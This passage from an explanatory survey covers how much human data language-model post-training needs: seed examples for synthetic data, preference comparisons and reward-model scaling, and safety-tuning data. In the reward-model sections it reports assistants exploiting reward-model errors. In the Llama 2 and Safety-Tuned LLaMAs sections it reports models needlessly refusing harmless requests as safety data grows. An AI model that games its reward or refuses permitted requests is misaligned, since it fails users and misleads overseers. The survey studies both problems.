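| | New questions | 71.2 | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | New answers | 60.8 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| | Rephrased questions | 61.9 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| | New questions | 73.1 | 77.3 | 78.3 |

Adding seeds helped more when the model wrote only new answers than when it wrote new questions. In mathematics, going from 100 seeds to the full set added 34 points with new answers only and 15 with new questions. For database queries, the gains were 32 and 3 points. If a model can write good questions, they provide much of the benefit of extra human-written ones.

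Repeating the same few questions could lower accuracy. When only new answers were generated for 100 seed questions, accuracy on database queries rose to 49.3% at 10,000 generated examples and then fell to 40.7% at 100,000. The researchers attribute such falls to overfitting.

The grid also shows roughly how many generated examples each human question can replace. With new questions, 1,000 seeds and 25,000 generated examples did as well as or slightly better than 100 seeds and 100,000 generated examples on all three tasks. The extra 900 human questions therefore replaced about 75,000 generated examples, or roughly 80 each. On database queries, 7,000 seeds with 50,000 generated examples matched 1,000 seeds with 100,000, so each question added after the first 1,000 replaced only about eight.

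Each test had about 1,000 questions, so a difference of less than about four points between two models could be chance. When the model wrote new questions, the gain on database queries from 100 to 7,000 seeds was below that threshold. In mathematics, the gain from 100 to 1,000 seeds was clearly above it, and the further gain from 1,000 to 7,500 was borderline.

Chan and colleagues recommend different ways to use seeds depending on how many examples are generated per seed. When that number is low, new answers to the existing questions give the most accuracy for the money, because each takes one model query instead of two. New questions or rephrasings became the better choice at between 27 and 51 generated examples per seed with 100 seeds, and at about 18 on average with 1,000 seeds.

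These results apply to narrow skills, and the seeds and test questions came from the same benchmark. As in Ashok and May's experiments, some human questions may have helped by showing the model what the test looks like. Llama 2 7B Chat had also already been trained as an assistant, so turning a base model into a general assistant could require a different number of seeds.

### When more seeds stop helping

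Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, varied the same two numbers for a very different task, solving puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Each of the 100 seeds is a Python program that solves one puzzle and generates new grids for it, with a comment explaining the idea. GPT-4o-mini combined and modified these programs to create new puzzles.

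Generating more puzzles kept improving accuracy, but adding more seeds soon stopped helping. The researchers suggest that each seed introduces a few basic concepts, such as symmetry or counting, and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the concepts in the test. This explanation also fits the grid experiment, since an early question is more likely than a later one to introduce a new concept, but nobody tested it by counting the concepts.

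The count of a hundred seeds understates the human work and knowledge behind them. For each seed, a person had to solve the puzzle, write a program for it and explain the solution. The researchers also put code that was useful across many seeds into a shared library, which the generated programs could use.

Smaller experiments also found that using fewer seeds had limited effects. *DataEvolver* (2026) describes a system that uses seeds to specify the format and quality of the data it prepares. Its developers tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples, first with 20 seeds and then with 5. With 5 seeds, scores fell moderately on some tests but still beat ordinary tuning on six of seven. The result concerns how many seeds the system needs, not whether people must write them.

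*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) reports that changing the number of seed examples, drawn from a set of 16, had little effect on the quality of datasets generated from a detailed schema. The schema may supply much of the information that seeds would otherwise provide. But the experiment assessed only the generated data, and data that looks good doesn't always produce a better model.

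These results don't support recommending a single number of seeds. The gains ended within 100 seeds in the puzzle experiment, where each seed was a full program, but the thousandth seed was still useful in school mathematics, where each was a single question. Neither experiment covered a language with little text on the web, where a generator would have less knowledge of its own to add.

### Better generators from the same seeds

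Using a better generator can help more than adding seeds. Li, Hu and colleagues kept the same 100 puzzle seeds but replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4 for writing the descriptions of new puzzles, while GPT-4o-mini still wrote the code. The GPT-4 descriptions were richer and more diverse, and the combined system's accuracy on 400 test puzzles rose from 19.5% to 26.5%.

When Chan and colleagues had a weak generator, Llama 2 7B, write new mathematics questions from 1,000 seeds, the trained model's accuracy at 10,000 examples was about 15% lower than with stronger generators. The choice of generator made little difference for rephrased questions, because rephrasing keeps the content of the human question and so is easier for the generator.

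How the model expands the seed examples also matters. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) describes a version of Self-Instruct in which the model reasons step by step before it writes a problem. Training on 893 of these problems, filtered to remove poor ones, gave an average score of 50.9 on four tests, compared with 49.1 for 893 problems from ordinary Self-Instruct. The gain is small, and because the new version also added filters, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

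### What seeds contribute

The weak fourth set of seeds in *Unnatural Instructions* shows how one choice can spread through a dataset. Each seed had a field for limits on the answer, such as a list of permitted labels. The field was filled in for only one of the three seeds in the weak set, but for at least two in every other set. The model then left out the limits in 1,376 of the 2,000 examples it generated from the weak set, compared with between 28 and 880 for the other sets. When the researchers removed the field from the whole process, the score fell from 46.9 to 41.7. Including the field in the prompt therefore mattered more than using 15 seeds instead of three.

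Seeds can also give a generator examples of realistic work. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a system that creates tasks for AI agents in ordinary software. The paper compares tasks generated with and without seeds for three programs: the web browser Firefox, AstroImageJ, which astronomers use to analyse images, and Moodle, which schools use to run courses.

Without seeds, the tasks for Firefox and AstroImageJ mostly demonstrated features, such as exporting a security certificate or aligning a set of astronomical images, with little of the professional work that would give someone a reason to use them. The tasks were also simpler, and they were harder to reproduce because they depended more on outside websites. Seeds also led the generator to set up tasks with realistic data already in place.

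Moodle was a partial exception. The developers suggest that the generator had already learned a lot about Moodle's structure from pretraining. If so, seeds help most when pretraining covered a program's features but included few accounts of how people use it. This evidence comes from reading tasks for three programs qualitatively, not from measuring what a trained agent gained. It also compares human-written seeds only with no seeds, not with model-written ones, so it can't show that a person has to write them.

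The choice of seeds can matter as much as their number. *S³-R1* (2026) trained a model to search for information and answer questions in steps. The developers generated new examples from either difficult questions or randomly chosen, easier ones, and mixed them with the original training data. The model did better with the difficult seeds, but only when the developers also checked the generated examples. When they trained it on the generated examples alone, it made no progress.

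Li, Hu and colleagues also chose seeds by difficulty when they expanded their puzzle set. They ran their models on the puzzles available for training, found 60 that the models still struggled with, and wrote a seed for each, bringing the total to 160. With these seeds, 200,000 generated puzzles and more attempts at each test puzzle, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 37.5%. Because the numbers of seeds, generated puzzles and attempts changed together, the result doesn't show how much the 60 new seeds contributed.

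## Human comparisons between answers

Preference comparisons require even less human writing than seed examples, because a model writes both answers and a person only picks the better one, though annotators at Meta still wrote the prompts. Several teams have measured how much a reward model improves when the number of comparisons doubles, but the assistant trained against that reward model may improve much less.

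### The ranking loss in numbers

Training a reward model means lowering the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ is the score of the other. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss in training a model to summarise Reddit posts, and InstructGPT and Llama 2 later used it too. The table shows the loss for some invented scores.

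| Score of the preferred answer | Score of the other | Probability given to the person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Training on a comparison widens the gap between the two scores, and the strength of this effect is 1 minus the probability in the table. The effect is therefore about 15 times as strong for the comparison in the last row as for the one in the first. Once a reward model confidently predicts a kind of choice, more comparisons of that kind change it very little.

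The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 1 and 0. The assumption behind the loss is called the Bradley–Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this assumption is useful because it gives a simple loss, and that using it does not mean human values are a single number. The score stands in for what people prefer and does not measure absolute quality.

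Touvron and colleagues also asked annotators how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. They subtracted a margin m, set by this rating, from the difference in scores, so the loss became −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m). With a margin of 1, the loss in the second row of the table rises from 0.31 to 0.69, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. In their test, margins of up to 1 raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% on all pairs. Margins three times as large raised accuracy on the clearest pairs slightly more but lowered it on near-ties.

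### What a single choice can teach

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, far less than a demonstration. If a model gives each token in a 200-token demonstration a probability of one half, the demonstration contains 200 bits that the model could not have predicted.

A person's choice between two answers usually carries less than one bit of information because people disagree. If 80% of people would choose the same answer, one person's choice carries only about 0.28 bits about which answer the majority prefers. Counting comparisons can also overstate how much information people provided. A ranking of nine answers, as in InstructGPT, yields 36 comparisons but at most 18.5 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. For example, if a person ranks A above B and B above C, we already know that they rank A above C.

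Most of the information in a demonstration is about one writer's choice of words, though, and much of it may not matter to the user. Touvron and colleagues argue that even skilled annotators vary considerably in how they write, and that a model trained on their demonstrations also learns from the poorly written ones. Its performance is also limited by what the best annotators can write. Comparisons avoid this limit because a person can often recognise a better answer without being able to write it.

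The summarisation experiment shows that comparisons can take a model beyond the demonstrations it started from. A 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained on comparisons, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. However, the human-written summaries came from Reddit users condensing their own posts, not from careful annotators, so the result does not show that the model had passed the best human writers.

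People can't reliably judge which of two long proofs or programs is correct if they can't check them. Stiennon and colleagues describe training models on human comparisons as an open problem for tasks that people can't easily evaluate.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta collected its 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew as the company added annotators and the annotators became faster. This table shows five of the batches.

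| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

The first seven batches contain a fifth of the comparisons, and the last three contain 45%. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the comparisons as they accumulated. Larger models were more accurate with the same amount of data. Accuracy was still rising when the last batch was added, so the team concluded that more annotation would have improved it further.

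The accuracy of the finished reward models depended on how close the two answers were. The table shows how often each model picked the same answer as the annotator on held-out comparisons of the kind it was built for.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model (%) | Safety model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
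| All pairs | 63.2 | 64.5 |

Overall accuracy was only 63% after more than a million comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, partly because many of the pairs were close. The annotators may also have been close to guessing on those pairs, in which case more data would not help. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on the clearer pairs more important for improving the assistant. The helpfulness model still had much room for improvement there, since it got about one in five of the clearest pairs wrong.

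A reward model's average accuracy also depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. If a test set had 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of its pairs in the four categories, from clearest to closest, the helpfulness model would score 67.6%. With shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the same model would score 61.7%, about six points lower, because more of the pairs would contain similar answers.

### Comparisons that go out of date

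As Llama 2-Chat improved, the answers that annotators compared became more alike. The share of near-ties in each batch rose sharply and the share of clear preferences fell, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers. Meta had also asked them to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones.

Meta collected new comparisons every week because comparisons of an older assistant's answers don't prepare a reward model to judge a newer one's. For example, an early assistant might often answer only part of a question. Annotators would mark the complete answers as better, and the reward model would learn to score completeness. After training, nearly all the assistant's answers would be complete, and the difference between good and bad ones might be accuracy or tone, which the early comparisons hardly covered. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy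 can quickly degrade in this situation, so they gathered new comparisons with the latest version of the assistant before each round of training.

The same number of comparisons can therefore be more or less useful depending on when people make them. If Meta had collected all 1.4 million in the first week, nearly all of them would have been about mistakes that later versions no longer made. But the report doesn't show how much the timing mattered, because it doesn't test fresh comparisons against an equal number of old ones.

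The scaling result is also hard to interpret because each point on Meta's curve adds newer data as well as more data. If the researchers tested on held-out pairs from all 14 batches, as they did for the accuracies in the table, adding later batches also made the training data more like the test data. Part of the rise would then come from this similarity rather than from the larger number of comparisons.

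Answers from older versions of the assistant still had some value. In early rounds, Meta trained each version only on the best answers sampled from the version before it. The third version became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues report that including top answers from all earlier rounds fixed this, but they give no figures.

### What a doubling adds to accuracy

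Other teams have measured curves for human comparisons on smaller datasets. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. *WebGPT* (2021) reports a similar experiment for a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula for comparisons of helpfulness:

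accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons. The figures for Anthropic in the table assume a natural logarithm.

| What people compared | Points gained by doubling the comparisons | Points gained by doubling the reward model's size |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Answers to questions | 1.8 | 0.4 |
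| Helpfulness in conversation | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Doubling the data gained between 1 and 2 points on all three tasks, although the tasks are quite different. For summaries, training a larger reward model helped more than adding comparisons, but for the other two tasks adding comparisons helped more.

Because each added point of accuracy takes roughly a doubling of the data, large gains require far more comparisons. By Anthropic's formula, going from 80,000 comparisons to 2.2 million, or 28 times as many, adds five points. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because disagreement between people limits how high accuracy can go. Even within the range Anthropic tested, it fitted only the helpfulness data well. On another set of comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula described it.

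### The first two thousand comparisons

These curves describe reward models that have already learned something. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested smaller amounts of data in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its labels.

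With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, but the researchers note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup.

The small datasets also gave the models fewer updates, so Gao and colleagues checked whether that was the cause. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the result, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Touvron and colleagues trained on their comparisons only once because more passes led to overfitting. By contrast, in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments with long reasoning demonstrations, repeating a few hundred examples worked better than adding new ones.

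The figure of 2,000 comparisons is a poor estimate of the minimum a developer needs today. The gold model's labels always favored the answer with the higher score, whereas people are inconsistent, so a developer might need more comparisons when using human labels, or fewer when starting from a newer base model. In 2026, another team's curve started at 600 comparisons and rose steadily from there.

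### A curve flatter than a logarithm

That team, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much better an assistant's answers can become with a given number of comparisons, instead of the reward model's accuracy. They first derived a limit. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't help anyone find an answer better than the best of those 2M. The best of many random draws from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of half as many. The full limit on the average gain is

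gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt and K measures how far the assistant may move from its starting behaviour. If p is 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and 100,000 allow at most 4.9. The formula also implies that K should grow with the data. An assistant that moves too little wastes comparisons, and one that moves too far exploits errors in the reward model.

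They then tested the shape of the curve. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels, which the team used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt in a test set, a small model wrote up to 8,192 answers, the trained reward model picked one, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored it. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of labels. For the smallest reward model, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a plain logarithm and 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. The difference between the first two fits was statistically significant only for the two larger reward models.

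Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, and the test required them to, because none of its prompts were in the training data. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain the curve, even though it predicts its shape.

Larger datasets also meant more prompts and more training updates. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons and training made one pass over the data, so the number of updates grew from one to 500. Some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts or from longer training.

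The variety of prompts probably matters. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions, varying the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For a dataset of a given size, more questions with fewer solutions each consistently worked better. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong rather than recording people's preferences, so the result may not carry over to chat. But it agrees with the evidence on demonstrations that new kinds of requests help more than additional examples of the same kinds.

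### Wrong labels

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels. The labelling model chose between answers at random, favouring the one with the higher score, rather than always choosing it. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The gain still grew roughly as √(log M), though the fit was looser, with R² values of about 0.95 to 0.96. R² measures how well the curve's shape fits, not the size of the gain, so a developer can't use it to work out how many extra comparisons the noise makes necessary.

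Even with a third of the labels changed, this kind of noise is relatively mild. A label was most likely to change when the two answers were almost equally good, and mistakes there do little harm. The errors were also independent, so they tend to cancel out as the data grows. But human annotators can make the same mistake. If most of them prefer the longer answer when in doubt, more comparisons will strengthen that preference in the reward model.

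Stiennon and colleagues' reward model learned to prefer longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model chose the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. More labels from the same annotators might not have reduced this difference.

This problem was larger in an earlier OpenAI project, where annotators gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were poor. For the Reddit project, the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%, with a margin of error of several points). The count of 64,832 comparisons leaves out most of this effort, which took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a good deal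 of the researchers' time.

Pooling all the available comparisons can produce a worse reward model than choosing them carefully. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a mixture of preference data that people and models curated together. None of the reward models trained on each of the popular open preference datasets, or on all of them combined, beat the one trained on this mixture. The datasets also differ in content, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

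*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that enlarging a reward model's training set improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, by an amount that depended on the dataset. Accuracy on RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, did not always improve and sometimes fell. A likely reason is that the held-out pairs share the training data's types of prompts and its annotators' habits, so a reward model can get better at predicting preferences in those pairs without getting better at judging answers in general.

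### From a better reward model to a better assistant

Touvron and colleagues write that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the assistant. In practice other things are rarely equal, because training pushes the assistant toward answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization models against the same reward model, some lightly and others much harder, and had people judge the summaries. Light training improved them. With further training, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but people liked the summaries less and less. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

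Gao and colleagues described the rise and fall with a formula. When the assistant writes several answers and the reward model picks the best, the true gain is

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of K, the distance from the starting behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. If a better reward model halves β, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. The better reward model allows the developer to train harder before the assistant gets worse.

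In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on more comparisons led to better true scores and less exploitation, although α and β didn't change with the amount of data in a regular way. The researchers also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally hard to exploit, whatever their size and training data. If so, it makes sense to improve accuracy on held-out pairs. Penalising the assistant for moving away from its starting behaviour worked no better than stopping training early, so it could not replace better data, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

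Hou and colleagues found that training an assistant against a reward model improved its answers much less than using the reward model to choose among several of them. They trained GLM4-9B, an open model, on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but scores on tests of mathematics and code improved quickly at first and then hardly moved. Training raised the average score over five benchmarks from 50.7% to 52.3% with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Larger assistants also benefited less from training. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter assistant to 1.9 for one with 200 billion.

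On AlignBench, a test of general conversation, the assistant trained with the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfit to noise in human preferences. But most of their tests measure reasoning, while human comparisons are mainly meant to improve helpfulness and tone, so small gains on mathematics don't show that comparisons had stopped helping.

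Adding prompts at this stage can even do harm. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the assistant noticeably worse. The researchers attribute this to a scarcity of good training prompts. These prompts had no comparisons attached, so the result applies to using a reward model, not to the data needed to train one.

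Meta's assistant improved over five rounds as comparisons accumulated. By the last round, GPT-4 rated its answers above ChatGPT's more than 60% of the time. But the prompts, the reward models and eventually the training method also changed between rounds. The improvement is good evidence that the whole process worked, but it can't show what the last 250,000 comparisons added.

### Which pairs to show to a person

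Models can also compare answers. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, one human comparison costs as much as 130 synthetic ones. Whether human labels are worth paying for therefore depends on which pairs a model gets wrong.

Meta's own reward model agreed with the company's annotators on 63.2% of the helpfulness pairs. The 2023 version of GPT-4, asked to choose the better of two answers, agreed on 58.6%, and a public reward model from the Open Assistant project agreed on 53.8%. These results suggest that human comparisons made under a company's own guidelines gave its reward model information that a general judge lacked. However, the gap with GPT-4 was under five points, and newer judges may have closed it.

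A developer with a limited budget should pay for human labels mainly where people agree with one another and the model judge is wrong. That rules out the clearest safety pairs, since Meta's reward model already got 94% of them right. It also rules out the closest pairs if people are only guessing, which the developer can check by having several people judge the same pairs. If they agree, they are noticing something that the model's judgments don't reflect, but if they disagree, further labels are mostly wasted.

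One way to find useful pairs is to have a model judge all of them and send people only the ones it is unsure about. This would miss cases where the model is confident but wrong, such as a long, fluent answer with a false claim, so people would also have to check a random sample of the confident judgements. The experiments described here don't measure how small the human share of the judgements could be before the reward model gets worse.

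### Comparisons or demonstrations

It is hard to say whether an hour of an annotator's time is better spent comparing answers or writing demonstrations. *WebGPT* measures the effect of adding more of each. Doubling the demonstrations raised the score that a separate reward model gave to the assistant's answers by about 0.13, and doubling the comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 points. These gains can't be compared directly because they are in different units and apply to different models.

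Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarization gives more direct evidence. They tuned models on about 95% of a filtered dataset of 123,169 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. People preferred the summaries of one such model to the human-written ones 43% of the time. For a model one-tenth the size that was also trained on human comparisons, the figure was 61%. Training on comparisons clearly improved the summaries in a way that training on more than 100,000 demonstrations had not.

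But those demonstrations came free from Reddit, while the comparisons came from trained, supervised annotators. The researchers wanted to test an equal amount of high-quality human writing, but couldn't afford it after paying for the comparisons. Length also accounted for about a third of the advantage that comparisons gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The experiment shows that careful comparisons can improve on demonstrations written with less care. Meta acted on a stronger claim when it moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

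The order also matters. In all of these projects, the assistant learned from demonstrations first, and people then compared its answers. Someone choosing between two answers can only reward what the model already produces at least some of the time. If a base model never writes a usable answer to some kind of request, annotators can only choose between two failures, and a few demonstrations would probably help more than any number of comparisons. Once the model's answers are about as good as the annotators' own, comparisons help more, because a person can still tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

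## Examples and principles meant to teach values

Most demonstrations and comparisons teach an assistant to answer well. Developers also use them to teach it when not to answer, and how to handle questions about violence, prejudice or politics. Developers have often used very little human writing for this. LIMA's training set had 13 refusals, and some methods need people to write only a short list of principles.

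This training differs from general instruction tuning because the assistant has to learn to judge which requests to refuse. It may explain how to poison a person, or it may refuse to explain how to kill weeds. Examples that prevent the first mistake can cause the second. An assistant that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, so a study that counts only harmful answers can't show when a developer has added too many safety examples.

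### Eighty questions and answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison (2021) changed GPT-3's answers on sensitive topics with only 80 examples. They chose eight categories, including terrorism, relationships and political opinions, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each, guided by US and international human rights law. On beauty, for instance, they wanted the model to oppose unhealthy standards and treat attractiveness as subjective.

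A professional writer then answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Only ten of the questions covered categories where the model had done badly. The other 70 were on broad topics such as history, science and government policy, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The researchers tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on this set. As a control, they tuned the same models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia.

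They tested the models with five new questions per category. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The models tuned on the 80 examples scored higher than the base and control models, and their ratings rose with model size. The tuned models also produced less toxic text according to an automatic score, and the largest models improved the most. Base models became more toxic as they grew, so the larger ones also had more toxicity to reduce. On most capability tests, the tuned 175-billion-parameter model stayed within one percentage point of its base model.

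The gains varied widely by category. The average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.58 for political opinions and from 3.04 to 4.23 for relationships, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism.

Solaiman and Dennison chose the size of their dataset after a pilot in which they tuned the largest model on increasing numbers of examples. The results mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. But the pilot measured punctuation, response length and whether the model answered the question, which are all matters of format. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that models learn format from the first hundred examples. The pilot therefore doesn't show how many examples the model needed to learn the intended positions.

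The control has a similar weakness. The 80 examples taught GPT-3 to answer questions in a calm, encyclopedic style, but a passage about astronomy doesn't teach it to answer questions. Base GPT-3 sometimes answered with jokes or insults, so learning the style alone could have raised its ratings. Eighty neutral answers by the same writer would have been a better control. The researchers suggest another control, a set of examples that express the opposite values.

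The researchers first tried examples that one of them had written, but the tuned model's answers were poor and seemed more biased, so they hired the professional writer. Besides skilled writing, the 80 examples depended on position statements, outlines for the ten targeted answers and a round of testing to find the model's weak categories.

### Two thousand safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The harmful requests came from an Anthropic dataset in which hired workers had tried to provoke an assistant. GPT-3.5 turned the workers' questions into instructions and wrote the safe responses, most of them refusals, which the researchers then reviewed.

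The largest training set had only about 9% more examples than the smallest, so the amount of training hardly changed between these runs. This makes the experiment easier to interpret than most experiments on general instruction data.

Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. The researchers scored harm with a model trained on human ratings of conversations. LLaMA 7B's answers became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and the researchers judged 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training set, enough to reduce harm substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

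Adding safety examples had little effect on ordinary benchmarks. The model scored 77.2% on BoolQ, a reading test, with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000, and its win rate on part of AlpacaEval stayed between 30% and 34%. But with 2,000 safety examples, it responded with unnecessary caution or a refusal to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 points, but even the low end of that range would be a serious fault in a public assistant.

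Bianchi and colleagues trained on at most 2,000 safety examples, but they expect that a large enough number would damage the model's general behaviour too.

### Meta's hundred thousand safety samples

Meta ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale for Llama 2. Its annotators had started by writing provocative prompts and safe answers to them. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the team switched to preference comparisons because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than an average annotator's.

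Touvron and colleagues measured the effect of safety data by training six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. They then scored the six models with their own reward models. The average safety score rose each time the share of safety data increased, and the very unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The team considers those answers the main problem, because safety failures tend to come from a small number of unusual cases. The average helpfulness score did not fall, possibly because the models already had plenty of helpfulness data.

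The models did refuse more harmless requests, however.

| Test prompts | Lowest rate of needless refusal | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% (1 prompt) | 0.05% (8 prompts) |
| 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 15% | 27% |

The rates of needless refusal rose with the share of safety data. On the 210 prompts, the rise is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. One of these prompts asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, and the model refused because it mistook the sweet for the drug. Needless refusals were too rare on ordinary prompts to have much effect on the average helpfulness score.

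The average safety score can also rise for the wrong reason. In one example, the model had to play a woman who hates pineapple on pizza and reply to an invitation to go out for a slice. The model trained without safety data accepted. The model trained on all the safety data declined, and objected to calling food an abomination when other people might like it. Its answer scored higher on safety (0.70 against 0.58) but much lower on helpfulness (0.04 against 0.84). Meta chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how much of the overall rise came from answers like this.

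The number of examples a model needs may also depend on its pretraining. Meta had removed little toxic text from Llama 2's pretraining data. Touvron and colleagues observed that models pretrained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe.

### Where the two costs balance

When the two experiments used the most safety data, its share was nearly the same, about 9% for Bianchi and colleagues and 10% for Meta, although the number of safety examples differed fifty-fold. Needless refusals increased in both, so the share may matter more than the number, but the two teams used different training methods and tests.

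To choose a dose, a developer needs to consider harmful answers and needless refusals together. If n is the number of safety examples, the total cost is

cost(n) = a·H(n) + b·R(n),

where H is the share of harmful requests that the assistant answers and R the share of suspicious-sounding but harmless requests that it refuses. The weights a and b reflect how often each kind of request arrives and how much damage each mistake does. The cost is lowest where

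−a·H′(n) = b·R′(n).

H′ and R′ are the changes in H and R from one more example. At that point, the harm another example prevents exactly offsets the needless refusals it causes.

The next table uses invented numbers. Out of every 10,000 requests, 10 are harmful and 100 only sound harmful. Every 200 safety examples halve the rate of harmful answers, and every 100 add 2.5 percentage points to the rate of needless refusals. A needless refusal carries a penalty of 1, and a harmful answer carries a penalty of either 5 or 20.

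| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Total cost if a harmful answer costs 5 | Total cost if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5 | 35 | 125 |
| 100 | 42 | 7.5 | 29 | 92 |
| 300 | 21 | 12.5 | 23 | 55 |
| 500 | 11 | 17.5 | 23 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 30 | 31 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

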